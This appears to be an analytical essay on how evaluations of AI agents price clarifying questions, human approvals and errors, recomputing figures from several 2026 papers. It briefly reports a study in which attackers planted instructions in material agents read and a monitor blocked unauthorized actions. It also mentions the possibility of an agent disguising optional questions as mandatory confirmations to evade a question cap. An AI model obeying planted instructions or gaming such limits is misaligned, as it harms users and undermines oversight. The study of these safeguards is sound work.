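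The question "Is the milk for a guest?" is less useful. Suppose the chance of a yes is 20%. A yes would raise the chance that she needs lactose-free milk to 50%, while a no would lower it to 25%. The best choice is the lactose-free carton after a yes, worth 0.80, and the ordinary carton after a no, worth 0.75. The average is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.76, so the question is worth 0.04.

At a price of 0.05 per question, the agent asks about lactose. It would not ask about the guest even if it had no other question to ask. At 0.30, it asks nothing and buys the lactose-free carton.

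The rule counts only the expected gain from the next question, so it can stop asking too early. In Dong and colleagues' animal game, there are 100 possible animals. If all are equally likely, one yes-or-no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2% on average, so the first question is worth 0.01. Yet seven questions that each halve the remaining possibilities would identify the animal, for a total gain of 0.99, or about 0.14 per question. At a price of 0.05 per question, a rule that calculated the one-step gain exactly would never ask the first question.

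Dong and colleagues' agent does start asking, apparently because it overestimates a question's value. Their worked example gives "Is the animal a mammal?" a value of 0.26. In the medical version, which has 15 diseases and gives 10 points for the right one, the estimate for the opening question is 0.6, close to the 10/15 = 0.67 that equal odds would give. So the overestimate in the animal game may help by making up for the short lookahead, but nobody designed it to, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel at every price.

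An agent may barely respond to the price it is given. Dong and colleagues ran the rule with c set at 0.01 and at 0.05. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, the higher price cut the average number of animal questions from 8.5 to 4.2, and accuracy fell from 28% to 15%. On GPT-4, the average fell only from 11.8 to 11.5. The GPT-4 agent hardly took the price into account, but an experimenter who saw only that result might conclude that questions are worth asking at either price.

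### The price sweep

Dong and colleagues also varied c from 0.01 to 0.20 on Mixed 20 Questions, which combines the animal game with medical diagnosis. They compared their rule with simpler stopping rules: asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold, and asking no questions. They tried nine settings and reported the best two results at each value of c.

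| Price per question | Best simple method | Score | Second best | Score | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold 0.9 | 8.30 | 15 fixed questions | 8.10 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold 0.9 | 6.88 | Confidence threshold 0.9 | 6.80 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five fixed questions | 3.65 | Confidence threshold 0.5 | 3.64 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold 0.5 | 2.28 | Five fixed questions | 0.90 | 1.38 |
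| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | Five fixed questions | −4.60 | −0.96 |

(The 0.9 threshold appears twice at 0.02 with different scores, presumably because of a misprint.)

As the charge per question rises, the best simple method changes from asking until nearly sure, to asking a little, to asking nothing. Someone who ran this experiment only at 0.01 would recommend an agent that asks a lot, and someone who ran it only at 0.20 would recommend one that never asks.

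The paper's abstract reports that the rule gains up to 1.36 points "in high-cost settings", but that gain is at 0.05, the middle of the five prices. At 0.10, the rule trails a 0.5 threshold by 0.90 points, though that threshold is the best of several settings picked after the fact, while the rule needed no tuning. At 0.20, the rule trails asking nothing by 0.96 points, a loss that is harder to excuse because asking nothing has no setting to tune.

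With accurate probabilities, the rule could not do worse on average than an agent that asks nothing, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the price. The −0.96 therefore suggests that the agent misjudged what its questions were worth, unless it was bad luck. The agent valued the mammal question at 0.26, so it would ask it even at a price of 0.20. Asking also lowered the net score in the study's version of WebShop, where GPT-4 with c set at 0.05 asked 1.74 questions per task. The questions raised the average score from 0.54 to 0.61, but the charges came to 0.087, which left a net score of 0.52, below the 0.54 it got without asking.

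The scores in the table are not for a single game. An agent with a confidence threshold of 0.9 behaves the same at every price, so the drop from 8.30 to 6.88 when the price rises by 0.01 must come from the charge alone. That implies 142 questions, while one game allows at most 20. An appendix table for GPT-4 makes it possible to work out the unit. With five fixed questions, GPT-4 identified 24% of animals and 51% of diseases and scored 6.95 at a price of 0.01. Ten animal games and one diagnosis would give:

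10 × 0.24 + 1 × (0.51 × 10) − 55 × 0.01 = 6.95

The same sum at 0.05 gives 4.75, which also matches. In the sweep, the score for five fixed questions falls by 55 times any increase in price, which fits five questions in each of eleven games. Each figure is therefore a total over eleven games, out of a maximum of 20 points. The rule's best lead, 1.36 points, is about 7% of that maximum.

The sweep also disagrees with the appendix's table for Gemini-2.5-Flash on the same game. At a price of 0.01, the rule scores 8.64 in one table and 7.38 in the other, and asking nothing scores 0 in one and 0.70 in the other. In the appendix, the strongest simple method at 0.05 is a prompt that lets the model decide when to stop, and the rule beats it by only 0.26. The two tables may come from different runs. The general pattern, in which higher prices favour fewer questions, is more reliable than which method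 scores best at any one price.

### A price depends on the reward scale

To test whether agents respond to the stakes, Dong and colleagues made a correct diagnosis worth 10 points and a correct animal guess worth 1. Each question costs the same in both tasks, so at c = 0.05 it costs 0.5% of the reward for a correct diagnosis and 5% of the reward for a correct animal guess.

In the appendix results for Gemini, asking five fixed questions raised accuracy from 1% to 16% on animals and from 6% to 29% on diseases, an average gain per question of 3 and 4.6 percentage points. A correct answer earns ten times as much on diseases, so each question added 0.46 points to the score there and 0.03 on animals. If each question is charged at 0.05 points, asking all five lowers the net score on animals and raises it on diseases, mostly because of the difference in rewards.

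The mix of tasks matters for the same reason, even when the agent, the accuracy and the price stay the same. With ten animal games for every diagnosis, asking five fixed questions at a price of 0.20 each scores 4.5 − 11 = −6.5, against 0.70 for asking nothing. With one of each, asking scores 3.06 − 2 = 1.06, against 0.61 for asking nothing.

A flat price is easier to judge when it is stated as a fraction of something the reader understands. *CAPTURE* (2026) states it this way in a theoretical analysis of agents that remember a user's preferences and must tell a real change of mind from a false memory planted by an attacker. A wrong decision costs 1, and asking the user costs a fixed amount κ. If the user's answer is wrong with probability ε, an agent that asks and follows the answer has an expected loss of κ + ε, so it should ask when its own guess has a higher probability than κ + ε of being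 wrong. With κ = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, that threshold is 15%. Because both costs are in the same units, readers can debate whether a question is really a tenth as bad as a mistake.

### Prices hidden inside composite scores

Some benchmarks have no visible price because they fold questions into a single measure of quality. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, each task contains three to five "blockers", which are pieces of information that the agent needs and can get only by asking. A language model plays the human. If a question matches a blocker, it supplies the missing information, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The main measure, Ask-F1, combines two fractions:

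- precision: the share of questions that are relevant
- recall: the share of blockers that the agent resolves

**Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. The paper uses it to keep agents from raising their scores by asking about everything. In its example, an agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers has 80% recall and 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

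The implied price of an irrelevant question follows from the formula. If each relevant question resolves one blocker, then with r relevant questions, n questions in all and B blockers, Ask-F1 simplifies to 2r / (n + B). For an agent that resolves four of five blockers, this gives:

| Irrelevant questions | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.42 |
| 46 | 0.15 |

The first irrelevant question lowers the score by 0.089 and the forty-sixth by 0.003. By contrast, a real person would probably tolerate one pointless question but lose patience long before the forty-sixth. The implied penalty also depends on the number of blockers. For an agent that has resolved all of them, the first irrelevant question lowers the score by 0.14 in a task with three blockers and by 0.09 in a task with five.

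Ask-F1 does not charge for relevant questions. An agent that resolves five blockers with five questions scores a perfect 1, although someone had to answer all five. An agent that never asks scores zero even if it completes the task, because its recall is zero. This does little harm in this benchmark, which includes only tasks that agents almost never solve without asking. But Ask-F1 cannot be used to compare a gated configuration with an autonomous one, because the autonomous agent always scores zero.

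The hidden penalty for asking questions also changes how models rank. Of four models tested on software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most but had the lowest Ask-F1, at 28.2%, because 72% of its questions were irrelevant. GPT-5.4-Pro solved the fewest and had an Ask-F1 of 37.9%. All four solved so few tasks that their ranking by success is uncertain, but a company choosing between these two models would pick Claude Opus 4.6 based on tasks solved and GPT-5.4-Pro based on Ask-F1.

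The paper justifies giving precision and recall equal weight by saying that asking too much is as costly as asking too little, but it measures neither cost. The choice of weighting implicitly sets a price on questions. A standard variant of the formula counts recall more heavily, and with its usual weighting the agent that asked 50 questions would score 29% instead of 14.5%.

When the same team trained a model to ask better, they used different values. A relevant question earned 0.3, and an irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. They explain that the larger bonus encourages the model to explore while the penalty discourages noise. Under these rewards, a question is worth trying whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, and a final reward for the share of blockers found lowers that threshold further. This is sensible for a model that asks too little, but it encourages questions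 rather than charging for them.

In the follow-up, *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) report precision and recall separately. They treat recall as a sign of whether a user can trust the agent to raise problems, and precision as a sign of whether it can work without pestering her. With stronger instructions to ask, the share of tasks that the coding agent Codex solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 7.3% to 53.3%, and its average number of questions per pass rose from 0.5 to 4.7. They put no price on the extra 4.2 questions. If a pass means one attempt, the gain covers a price of up to about 0.11 of a solved task per question when the user answers for a single attempt, but only about 0.04 when she has to answer in all three.

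A composite score doesn't have to punish silence. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) tests agents that have to find a particular object and may ask for help. Each success counts as 1, multiplied by a discount for the questions asked:

**score = success × exp(−Σ wₜnₜ)**

Here nₜ is the number of questions of type t and wₜ is the weight for that type. With an invented weight of 0.1, two questions reduce a success to 0.82. An agent that never asks keeps its plain success rate, so it can compete fairly with one that does. Questions in failed attempts don't lower the score, because it is already zero. The weights are the same for every agent tested, and helpful questions are charged in full. The paper defends this as the conservative choice, since asking raises the score only if it improves success by enough to outweigh the charge. The score is calculated after the runs from stored question counts, so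 anyone with those counts could apply other weights without running the agents again.

### Raising the price during training

An agent trained with a price on each question can learn to ask better questions, or it can just ask fewer and fail more. In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) started from the reward R − wU, where R is task reward, U is the number of times the agent involves the user and w is the price. They tried three increasing values of w but don't state them in the text or explain the choice. Higher values reduced the load on the user but could also lower task success. They attribute the lower success to the reward being too sparse to teach the agent how to gather information well.

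They then set w to zero. Instead, they trained the agent on examples of good planning and added a small penalty, λ_ans, for involving the user twice in a row. They varied that penalty tenfold in a task where the agent has to work out a hidden formula:

| Penalty | Share of actions involving the user | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 24.2% | 0.73 |
| 0.002 | 21.5% | 0.69 |
| 0.005 | 20.6% | 0.67 |

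Yao and colleagues describe the results as stable, and the changes are small for a tenfold range, though they go in the expected direction, with less user involvement and slightly lower scores.

"Involving the user" has an unusual meaning here. It includes submitting an answer for feedback but not asking a clarification question, which counts as interacting with the environment. In another task, the agent identifies a hidden object by asking a language model yes-or-no questions, which also carry no user charge. The share of actions that involve the user is a poor measure of burden. An agent that submits two answers in five turns has a share of 40%. If it adds five free questions, the share drops to 20%, although the user still has two answers to check and may have five more questions to deal with.

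A training penalty of 0.002 differs from a price of 0.002 in a net score because the training method compares several attempts at the same task and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If every attempt fails, the penalties may be the only differences left, and dividing by the spread gives them as much influence as success and failure would otherwise have. A very small penalty can therefore change behaviour a great deal, and its size doesn't show how much anyone values the user's time.

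Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, adjust the penalty for each question automatically during training. They set a target for the average number of questions per task. After each batch of attempts, the program raises the penalty if the agent asked more than the target and lowers it, though never below zero, if the agent asked fewer. They chose this method because, with a fixed penalty, an experimenter has to search for the right value again for every target.

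In one experiment, a small coding model was trained on programming tasks with damaged instructions, and GPT-4o-mini answered its questions. Before training, the model asked 0.86 questions per task and passed 69.0% of the unit tests on average. With a target of 0.75 questions per task, the models from two training runs passed about 75% and 76% of the tests and asked fewer questions than before. With a target of 0.5, they passed 68.3% and 71.9%, which was not clearly different from the result before training, but they asked roughly half as many questions. Targets of 0 and 0.25 gave worse results than no training.

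Charging for questions during training doesn't have to lower success, at least when the untrained model asks badly. But much of the improvement over the untrained model came from training in general. Runs with loose targets, where the price stayed near zero, also beat the untrained model. Models trained with a target of 0.75 wrote better code than the untrained model even when both asked exactly one question.

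Rajput and Vogelstein conclude that beyond a certain point the burden of another question outweighs its benefit, but they never set a value for that burden. The conclusion holds above a target of 1.0, where raising the target brought no further gain, so any burden would be too much. Between 0.5 and 1.0, success was still rising, so whether the extra questions were worthwhile depends on the size of the burden, which the method was meant to avoid choosing.

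### The case for a linear charge

A flat price assumes that the tenth question is as burdensome as the first. Dong and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that modelling mental effort accurately is an open research problem and that a complicated cost function would add speculation to the experiment. They call the linear charge a reasonable first-order approximation, to be refined through research with users, and note that their rule would work with any other cost function.

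The defence is fair for an agent that asks one or two questions, but weaker for agents that ask ten or twenty, as theirs often do. Suppose that interrupting someone costs 0.04 and each question adds 0.01. One question then costs 0.05, the same as a flat price of 0.05 per question, but ten questions in one sitting cost 0.14 instead of 0.50. If the person instead grows more annoyed with each question, so that the first costs 0.01, the second 0.02 and so on, ten questions cost 0.55 and twenty cost 2.10, compared with 0.50 and 1.00 under the flat price.

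A linear charge also does not account for how the questions are spread over tasks. In the 100-task example, the gated agent could ask two questions in every task, or twenty in each of ten tasks and none in the other ninety. At a price of 0.05, the deduction averages 0.10 per task either way, but a user asked twenty questions in one task would probably find the agent more demanding than a user asked two.

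The argument for charging a flat price per question also doesn't establish what that price should be. Dong and colleagues test five prices and give no reason for any of them, yet changing the price alone changes the best simple method from asking until 90% sure to asking nothing.

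## Pricing approvals against the errors they stop

An approval doesn't tell the agent what the shopper wants, so it helps only when she says no. When she says yes to a carton of milk, the agent buys the carton it was going to buy anyway, and she has spent time looking at it. An experimenter who charges for approvals therefore also needs an *error cost*, the loss charged when a wrong action goes through.

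The 100-task example has no error cost, since a harmful mistake and an unfinished task both score 0. A refusal can therefore raise the score only if the agent then finds the right carton. At 0.05 each, the 300 approvals cost as much as 15 solved tasks. Suppose they stop ten harmful purchases and do nothing else. They are then worth having if a harmful purchase is worse than an unfinished task by more than 1.5 solved tasks. If the two count the same, the approvals are a pure loss. (An error cost can include the repair work discussed earlier, but then the experimenter shouldn't charge for repair separately.)

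### An approver who always agrees

An experimenter who scripts the simulated human to approve everything also guarantees that the gated agent does worse than the autonomous one, because both take the same actions and only the gated agent is charged for approvals.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, ran agents both with an approver that always agreed and with one that could refuse. The agents handled email, documents and purchasing, and in half the runs an attacker had planted instructions in the material they read. The approver that could refuse was an automatic monitor. It blocked an action if it found a breach of the user's instructions or lacked the evidence to decide. The results for the agent built on Llama-3.1-8B were:

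| | Always approve | Monitor can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks completed, of 120 | 104 | 100 |
| Unauthorized actions carried out, in 120 attacked runs | 52 | 6 |

With the monitor, four fewer tasks were completed, but 46 unauthorized actions were prevented. The monitor is therefore worth having if preventing one unauthorized action is worth more than 4/46, or about 0.09, of a completed task. This threshold applies when attackers reach half of the runs. If they reached one run in 100, preventing an unauthorized action would have to be worth more than about 8.6 completed tasks. Counting a human approver's time would raise both thresholds.

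### When to hand over

The simplest rule for weighing an approval against an error comes from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*. An agent has made a decision that is right with probability p. It can act on the decision or hand it over to a human. Handing over always costs the human's labour, c_l. Acting costs nothing if the decision is right and c_w if it is wrong. The expected costs are:

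- act: (1 − p) × c_w
- hand over: c_l

Handing over is cheaper when c_l < (1 − p) × c_w. Dividing by c_w and rearranging gives the threshold:

**hand over when p < 1 − c_l / c_w**

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on classifiers that can decline to answer.

Take an agent that is right 80% of the time, and let one handover cost 1 unit.

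| Cost of an error | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Cost of handing over | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 0.8 | 1 | Act |
| 5 | 80% | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 10 | 90% | 2 | 1 | Hand over |

The agent performs equally well in every row, but an experimenter who sets the penalty for an error at 4 will recommend autonomy, and one who sets it at 10 will recommend the approval gate.

The rule applies to each decision separately, so applying it to an average can miss a good gate. Suppose the agent makes 100 purchases and is right 80% of the time overall, but is 96% likely to be right on 50 of them and 64% likely on the other 50. With an error cost of 4, acting alone produces 20 errors and costs 80. Handing every purchase to a human costs 100. Handing over only the 50 doubtful ones costs 58, made up of 50 for the labour and 8 for the two errors among the rest. An experiment that compared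 autonomy only with a gate on every purchase would show that autonomy was cheaper and miss the selective gate, which is the cheapest of the three. The selective gate requires the agent to identify the doubtful purchases.

The rule also assumes that the human supplies the right decision. This suits the yes-or-no decisions that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied, but an approver who refuses a purchase may leave the task unfinished. The error cost in the formula should then be the cost of a wrong action minus the cost of no action. If the wrong milk costs 10 units and having no milk costs 6, a refusal saves only 4, and the agent that is right 80% of the time should go ahead without asking. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes a related argument that the priority of checking a language model's answer should depend on how likely the answer is to be wrong, whether the reviewer can do anything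 about it, how much is at stake and what the check costs.

All these thresholds change if the approver makes mistakes. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, review improved accuracy only when the reviewer was right more than about 93% of the time.

### Thresholds built into models

When an agent can choose whether to consult a human, its own threshold for doing so affects the result. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models, using records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether raters would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

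In each test, the model first made a prediction using a hint about how reliable a simple rule was, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. In the main test, nobody told the models how heavily to weigh an error or an escalation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which that line crosses 50%.

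The last column below applies the formula in reverse, to find the error cost at which each threshold would be the right one.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it, in handovers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
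| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were certain to be right, which no error cost could justify. The thresholds are rough because a straight line fits some models poorly, and a few models escalated more at some higher accuracy levels than at lower ones. But the thresholds differ greatly between models, and neither a model's size nor its family predicts the differences.

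Each model's escalation habits imply a price for human work, even before the experimenter sets one. When a decision is 80% likely to be right, GPT-5-mini would usually act and GPT-5-nano would usually escalate. Acting is cheaper on average if an error is priced at 4 handovers, but escalating is cheaper if it is priced at 10. An experiment with an optional gate could therefore reach opposite verdicts with two models from the same company at the same price. A mandatory gate avoids this problem because the agent must use it.

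Models also misjudge their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints and compared each model's escalation rate with its earlier results to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. Overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold. If an error costs four times as much as a handover, an agent that is right 70% of the time should hand over. If it estimates its accuracy at 80%, it will act, at an expected cost of 1.2 handovers instead of 1. Stating the costs in the prompt helps some models more than others.

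### A price from wages and lost customers

Few experimenters derive their prices from anything outside the experiment. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did so for content moderation. In their system, a language model judges whether texts and videos contain material such as hate or violence. A second program estimates the chance that each judgment is right and sends the doubtful ones to a human reviewer.

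The cost of a review was the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly pay. The cost of an error was the revenue the business was projected to lose from customers who left because of undetected mistakes. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error.

This is a better basis than a number picked for convenience, but it includes only the company's losses. If a violent video upsets a child and no customer leaves, the error counts as zero loss. A wider definition of harm would assign larger losses to errors and make review more worthwhile.

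At a ratio of 0.64, the threshold is 1 − 0.64 = 36%, so review is worthwhile only when the model is less than 36% likely to be right. On a yes-or-no judgment, a model that is right less than half the time would do better to give the opposite answer. So if the model's confidence estimates were accurate, review would never be the cheapest option, except perhaps where the model called the evidence or the rules inconclusive.

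Yet the system sent many judgments to reviewers. The reason seems to be the way Bachar and colleagues calculate the total:

**total cost = c_w × errors missed + (c_l − c_w) × errors caught + c_l × correct judgments reviewed**

The formula adds c_w to the total for a missed error and subtracts c_w for a caught one. Either entry alone would account for the benefit of catching the error, so the formula counts that benefit twice. Double counting raises the break-even confidence from 36% to 1 − 0.64/2 = 68%. In a search between 35% and 70%, the best threshold was consistently near 50%.

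The double counting greatly affects the reported saving. For GPT-4o-mini on a set of texts, Bachar and colleagues report a total cost of $38 with their method and $127 with no review, a saving of 70%. Their published accuracy figures imply that reviewers saw 148 of about 900 judgments and caught about 105 of the model's 150 errors. If each error counts once and costs 1 unit, the 45 missed errors and 148 reviews cost 45 + 0.64 × 148, or about 140 units, which is about 7% less than the 150 units with no review.

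The paper's method still does better than the simpler ones tested. The cheapest of those sent 331 of the judgments to reviewers, which would cost 212 units even if the reviewers caught every error. But by this count that simpler method is worse than no review, and a company might reasonably decide that the 7% saving from the paper's method doesn't justify a review team.

Bachar and colleagues also state that changing the cost ratio does not alter the rankings. In an appendix, they recalculated costs at ratios between 0.4 and 0.9, without changing which judgments went to review. The corresponding thresholds run from 60% down to 10%. In that range an error costs between 1.1 and 2.5 times as much as a review, so they did not test errors that cost 5 or 10 times as much.

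The appendix doesn't support the claim about rankings, because it leaves out the competing methods and so can't show whether their order stays the same. The order of the language models does change. On the video dataset, GPT-4o-mini has the lowest cost of nine models at a ratio of 0.64 and the highest at 0.4. The figures also seem to contain a mistake. If the same judgments go to review, a higher review cost can only raise the total, but GPT-4o-mini's total falls from 72 to 22 before rising to 96.

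### Errors of different sizes

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a table of costs instead of a single error cost, which would count a deleted database the same as a misspelled file name. He studies a guard for coding agents, a program that gives each proposed action a risk score and either lets the action through or sends it to a human. He labelled 125 actions himself: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

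| Turan's label | Cost if let through | Cost if sent to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

The table has no charge for sending an action to a human if the action needed approval. It therefore charges mainly for needless interruptions and leaves out much of the human's work, whereas c_l applies to every handover.

If an action is either safe or should be blocked, these costs imply that the guard should ask when the chance that it should be blocked exceeds 2%. If the action is either safe or in need of approval, the threshold is a one-in-six chance, or about 17%, that it needs approval.

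With these charges, the policy with the lowest total in Turan's test sent almost everything to the human. He acknowledges that his 50-to-1 ratio causes this result and that a less extreme ratio would favour letting more actions through.

The mix of actions matters at least as much. Two-thirds of the actions in the test were dangerous, because Turan deliberately collected hard cases. Sending all 125 to a human costs 42 + 31 = 73, while letting them all through costs 52 × 5 + 31 × 50 = 1,810. Even if every dangerous action cost only 1, letting them all through would cost 83, which is still more than 73. But if 990 of 1,000 actions were safe, eight needed approval and two should be blocked, then under the original table sending them all to a human would cost 992 and letting them all through would cost 140. A set of hard cases is a sensible test of a guard's judgment, but it can't show whether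 a gate is worth having in ordinary work.

The labels also affect the charge, because they decide which row of the table applies. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the roles of three reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. When an action's label changes from "needs approval" to "safe", an interruption that was free incurs a charge of 1, and letting the action through no longer incurs the 5-point penalty.

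Yu and colleagues varied the error cost directly. Their classifier predicts whether the water in part of the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon, and a reviewer can check its predictions. They set the cost of a review at 1, a false alarm at 3 and a missed warm day at 100, and call these numbers illustrative. With a perfect simulated reviewer, a prediction of safe water is worth checking if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a prediction of warm water is worth checking if that chance is more than 33%.

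They then varied the cost of a missed warm day and kept the same classifier. Their review policy began to cost less than fully automatic decisions when a missed day cost somewhere between 5 and 10 reviews. At 5, the review policy cost 0.275 per day, against 0.268 for automatic decisions. At 10, it cost 19% less than automatic decisions, and at 100 it cost 78% less.

### How long an approval takes

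The other half of the ratio, the labour cost, is easier to measure. In a second part of their study, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions proposed by an agent. Each person made 12 decisions, for a total of 960, and half of the proposals broke the user's instructions. The volunteers were split equally among four interfaces:

- a short description of the action
- the exact details, such as the file and recipient
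- the details, the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in time order
- the same information as in the log, organised around what the action would bring about

The last column below shows the cost of the approver's time for each harmful action stopped, assuming that this time costs one cent per second ($36 an hour) and that one proposal in 100 is harmful.

| Interface | Median decision time | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions refused | Cost per harmful action stopped |
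|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 55% | 8% | $36 |
| Exact details | 23.4 s | 43% | 10% | $41 |
| Log in time order | 38.6 s | 33% | 13% | $57 |
| Organised by consequence | 33.2 s | 24% | 14% | $44 |

An approval took more than twice as long with the log as with the short description, so an experimenter who charges for time has to say what the approver sees. The price and the rate of stopped errors should also come from the same interface. The short description cost 16 cents per approval, but people using it missed more than half of the harmful actions. Its price advantage over the consequence interface shrinks from a half per approval to less than a fifth per harmful action stopped.

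These times could decide the result of the 100-task example. With a charge of 0.05 per question and no error cost, the gated agent won only if an approval took less than about 53% of the effort of a question. If answering a question takes 40 seconds, an approval has to take less than about 21 seconds. Only the short description meets that limit, so the gated agent would win only with the interface that stops the fewest errors, which is a good reason to include an error cost.

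At the refusal rates in the table, approvers would turn down about 18 legitimate actions for every harmful one they stopped, whichever interface they used. If each of those refusals keeps the user's task from being finished, the loss would probably outweigh the few dollars of time spent reading. People who rarely see a harmful proposal would presumably refuse less often than these volunteers, but they might also catch fewer of the harmful ones.

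These figures are only a starting point for setting a charge. The volunteers were unpaid and judged invented situations, so employees who know the work could be faster or slower. The times are also medians, but a total charge should use the mean, which a few very long decisions can pull well above the median. Even an accurate mean treats review time as fixed, whereas *Queue & AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats it as the reviewer's choice. In its model, a reviewer spends no time on work that seems safe enough, and above a certain risk spends more time the riskier the work seems.

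### Errors priced in seconds

If people can repair an error, an experimenter can add the repair time to the time people spend on checks, and doesn't have to decide how much human work an error is worth. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) do this in *When Should Users Check?* to decide when an agent should stop for confirmation during a long task. If a check reveals a mistake, the user looks back through the steps to find where it began and tells the agent what to fix. The agent then redoes the work from that point. Their program estimates the time for each part and places the checks to minimize the expected total.

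An invented example shows the trade. An agent takes ten steps and the user always checks the result at the end. Looking back over a step takes 3 seconds and redoing one takes 5. An extra check after step 5 helps in one of two ways:

- If the agent has already made a mistake, it avoids redoing the last five steps, which saves 25 seconds.
- If the first mistake comes later, the user can skip the first five steps when looking for it, which saves 15 seconds.

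If each step has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of a mistake in the first five steps is about 23%, and the chance that the first mistake comes in the last five is about 17.5%. Counting only the first mistake, the extra check saves about 8 seconds on average, so it isn't worth having if it takes 10 seconds. If each step has only a 90% chance of being right, the same check saves about 14 seconds and is worth having.

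Zhou and colleagues tested their method with 48 people, who supervised agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took 13.5% less time with the scheduled checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred the scheduled checks. A person checked the agent's work in both versions, so the result supports checking earlier, but the study didn't compare an agent that needs approval with one that works alone.

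Their measure also counts a second spent waiting for the agent to redo a step the same as a second spent searching for the mistake. A user who can do something else while waiting would probably disagree. And the method works only if redoing the step fixes the mistake. The shopper can swap the milk in her cart in a few seconds before she pays, but an agent that has emailed her card number to a stranger can't undo that by repeating the step, so the experimenter still has to choose an error cost.

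## Capping questions or telling the agent to ask sparingly

An experimenter who can't justify a particular charge per question can limit the number of questions instead. A *question budget* is a hard cap on how many questions an agent may ask in one task. It is equivalent to charging nothing for each question up to the cap and an infinite amount for any question beyond it.

A cap can affect two agents differently even when a flat price charges them the same. In the earlier comparison of two versions of the gated agent, a cap of two questions per task has no effect on the version that asks two in every task, but it cuts the version that asks twenty in each of ten tasks from 200 questions to 20.

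A cap also doesn't discourage weak questions that fit within it. In the milk example from the discussion of flat prices, asking about lactose settles the choice between the two cartons, while asking whether the milk is for a guest barely helps. The agent loses nothing by asking both under a cap of two, but under a cap of one, asking about the guest uses up the allowance and leaves the agent with an expected score of 0.76 instead of 1. A tight cap therefore gives the agent a reason to avoid a poor question, since asking it means losing the value of a better one, but only if the agent knows about the cap.

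A cap on questions doesn't replace a charge for them when comparing a gated agent with an autonomous one. If the gated agent in the example asks exactly two questions in each task, a cap of two leaves its lead at 0.78 to 0.60, the same as with no charge. The cap limits how much human work the gated agent can use, but someone still has to judge whether that work is worth 18 more solved tasks.

### Designing the cap

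Zhang and colleagues state the cap in the agent's prompt and tell the agent to save its questions for cases where the answer would change what it does. Their results therefore reflect both the cap and the instruction, which can have opposite effects on how often the agent asks. On the shopping tasks, a cap of three raised the cost to the user by 10% compared with no cap. Blocking questions can only reduce asking, so the increase must come from the prompt's wording, which also signals that asking is acceptable. Llama-4-Maverick sent only 0.22 questions per shopping task without a cap. With a cap of three, it sent 0.36 more and scored 3.3 points higher.

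How the software handles a refused question also matters. In the customer-support tasks, it first tells the agent to proceed with what it knows and gives it two more tries. If the agent still asks, it gets a canned reply that the user has no time and that it should use reasonable defaults. If it keeps asking, it ends up sending the message, mentioned earlier, that it can make no further progress. For three GPT models, the rate of such messages was 6.2% under a cap of one, 3.8% under a cap of two and 2.6% under a cap of three. Part of the score lost to a tight cap may therefore come from agents that handle refusals badly, which a developer could probably fix without giving them more answers.

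Because exchanges that company rules require don't count toward the cap, an agent could get around it by presenting an optional question as a mandatory confirmation. The study shows little sign of this. Exempt requests rose from 3.44 per task without a cap to 3.70 under a cap of one, a difference within the margins of error, while optional requests fell by two. The exemption does inflate the savings, as the earlier recount for a cap of one showed. If exempt requests counted as one unit each, caps of two and three would save 27% and 17% of the user's burden, about half of what they save when those requests aren't counted.

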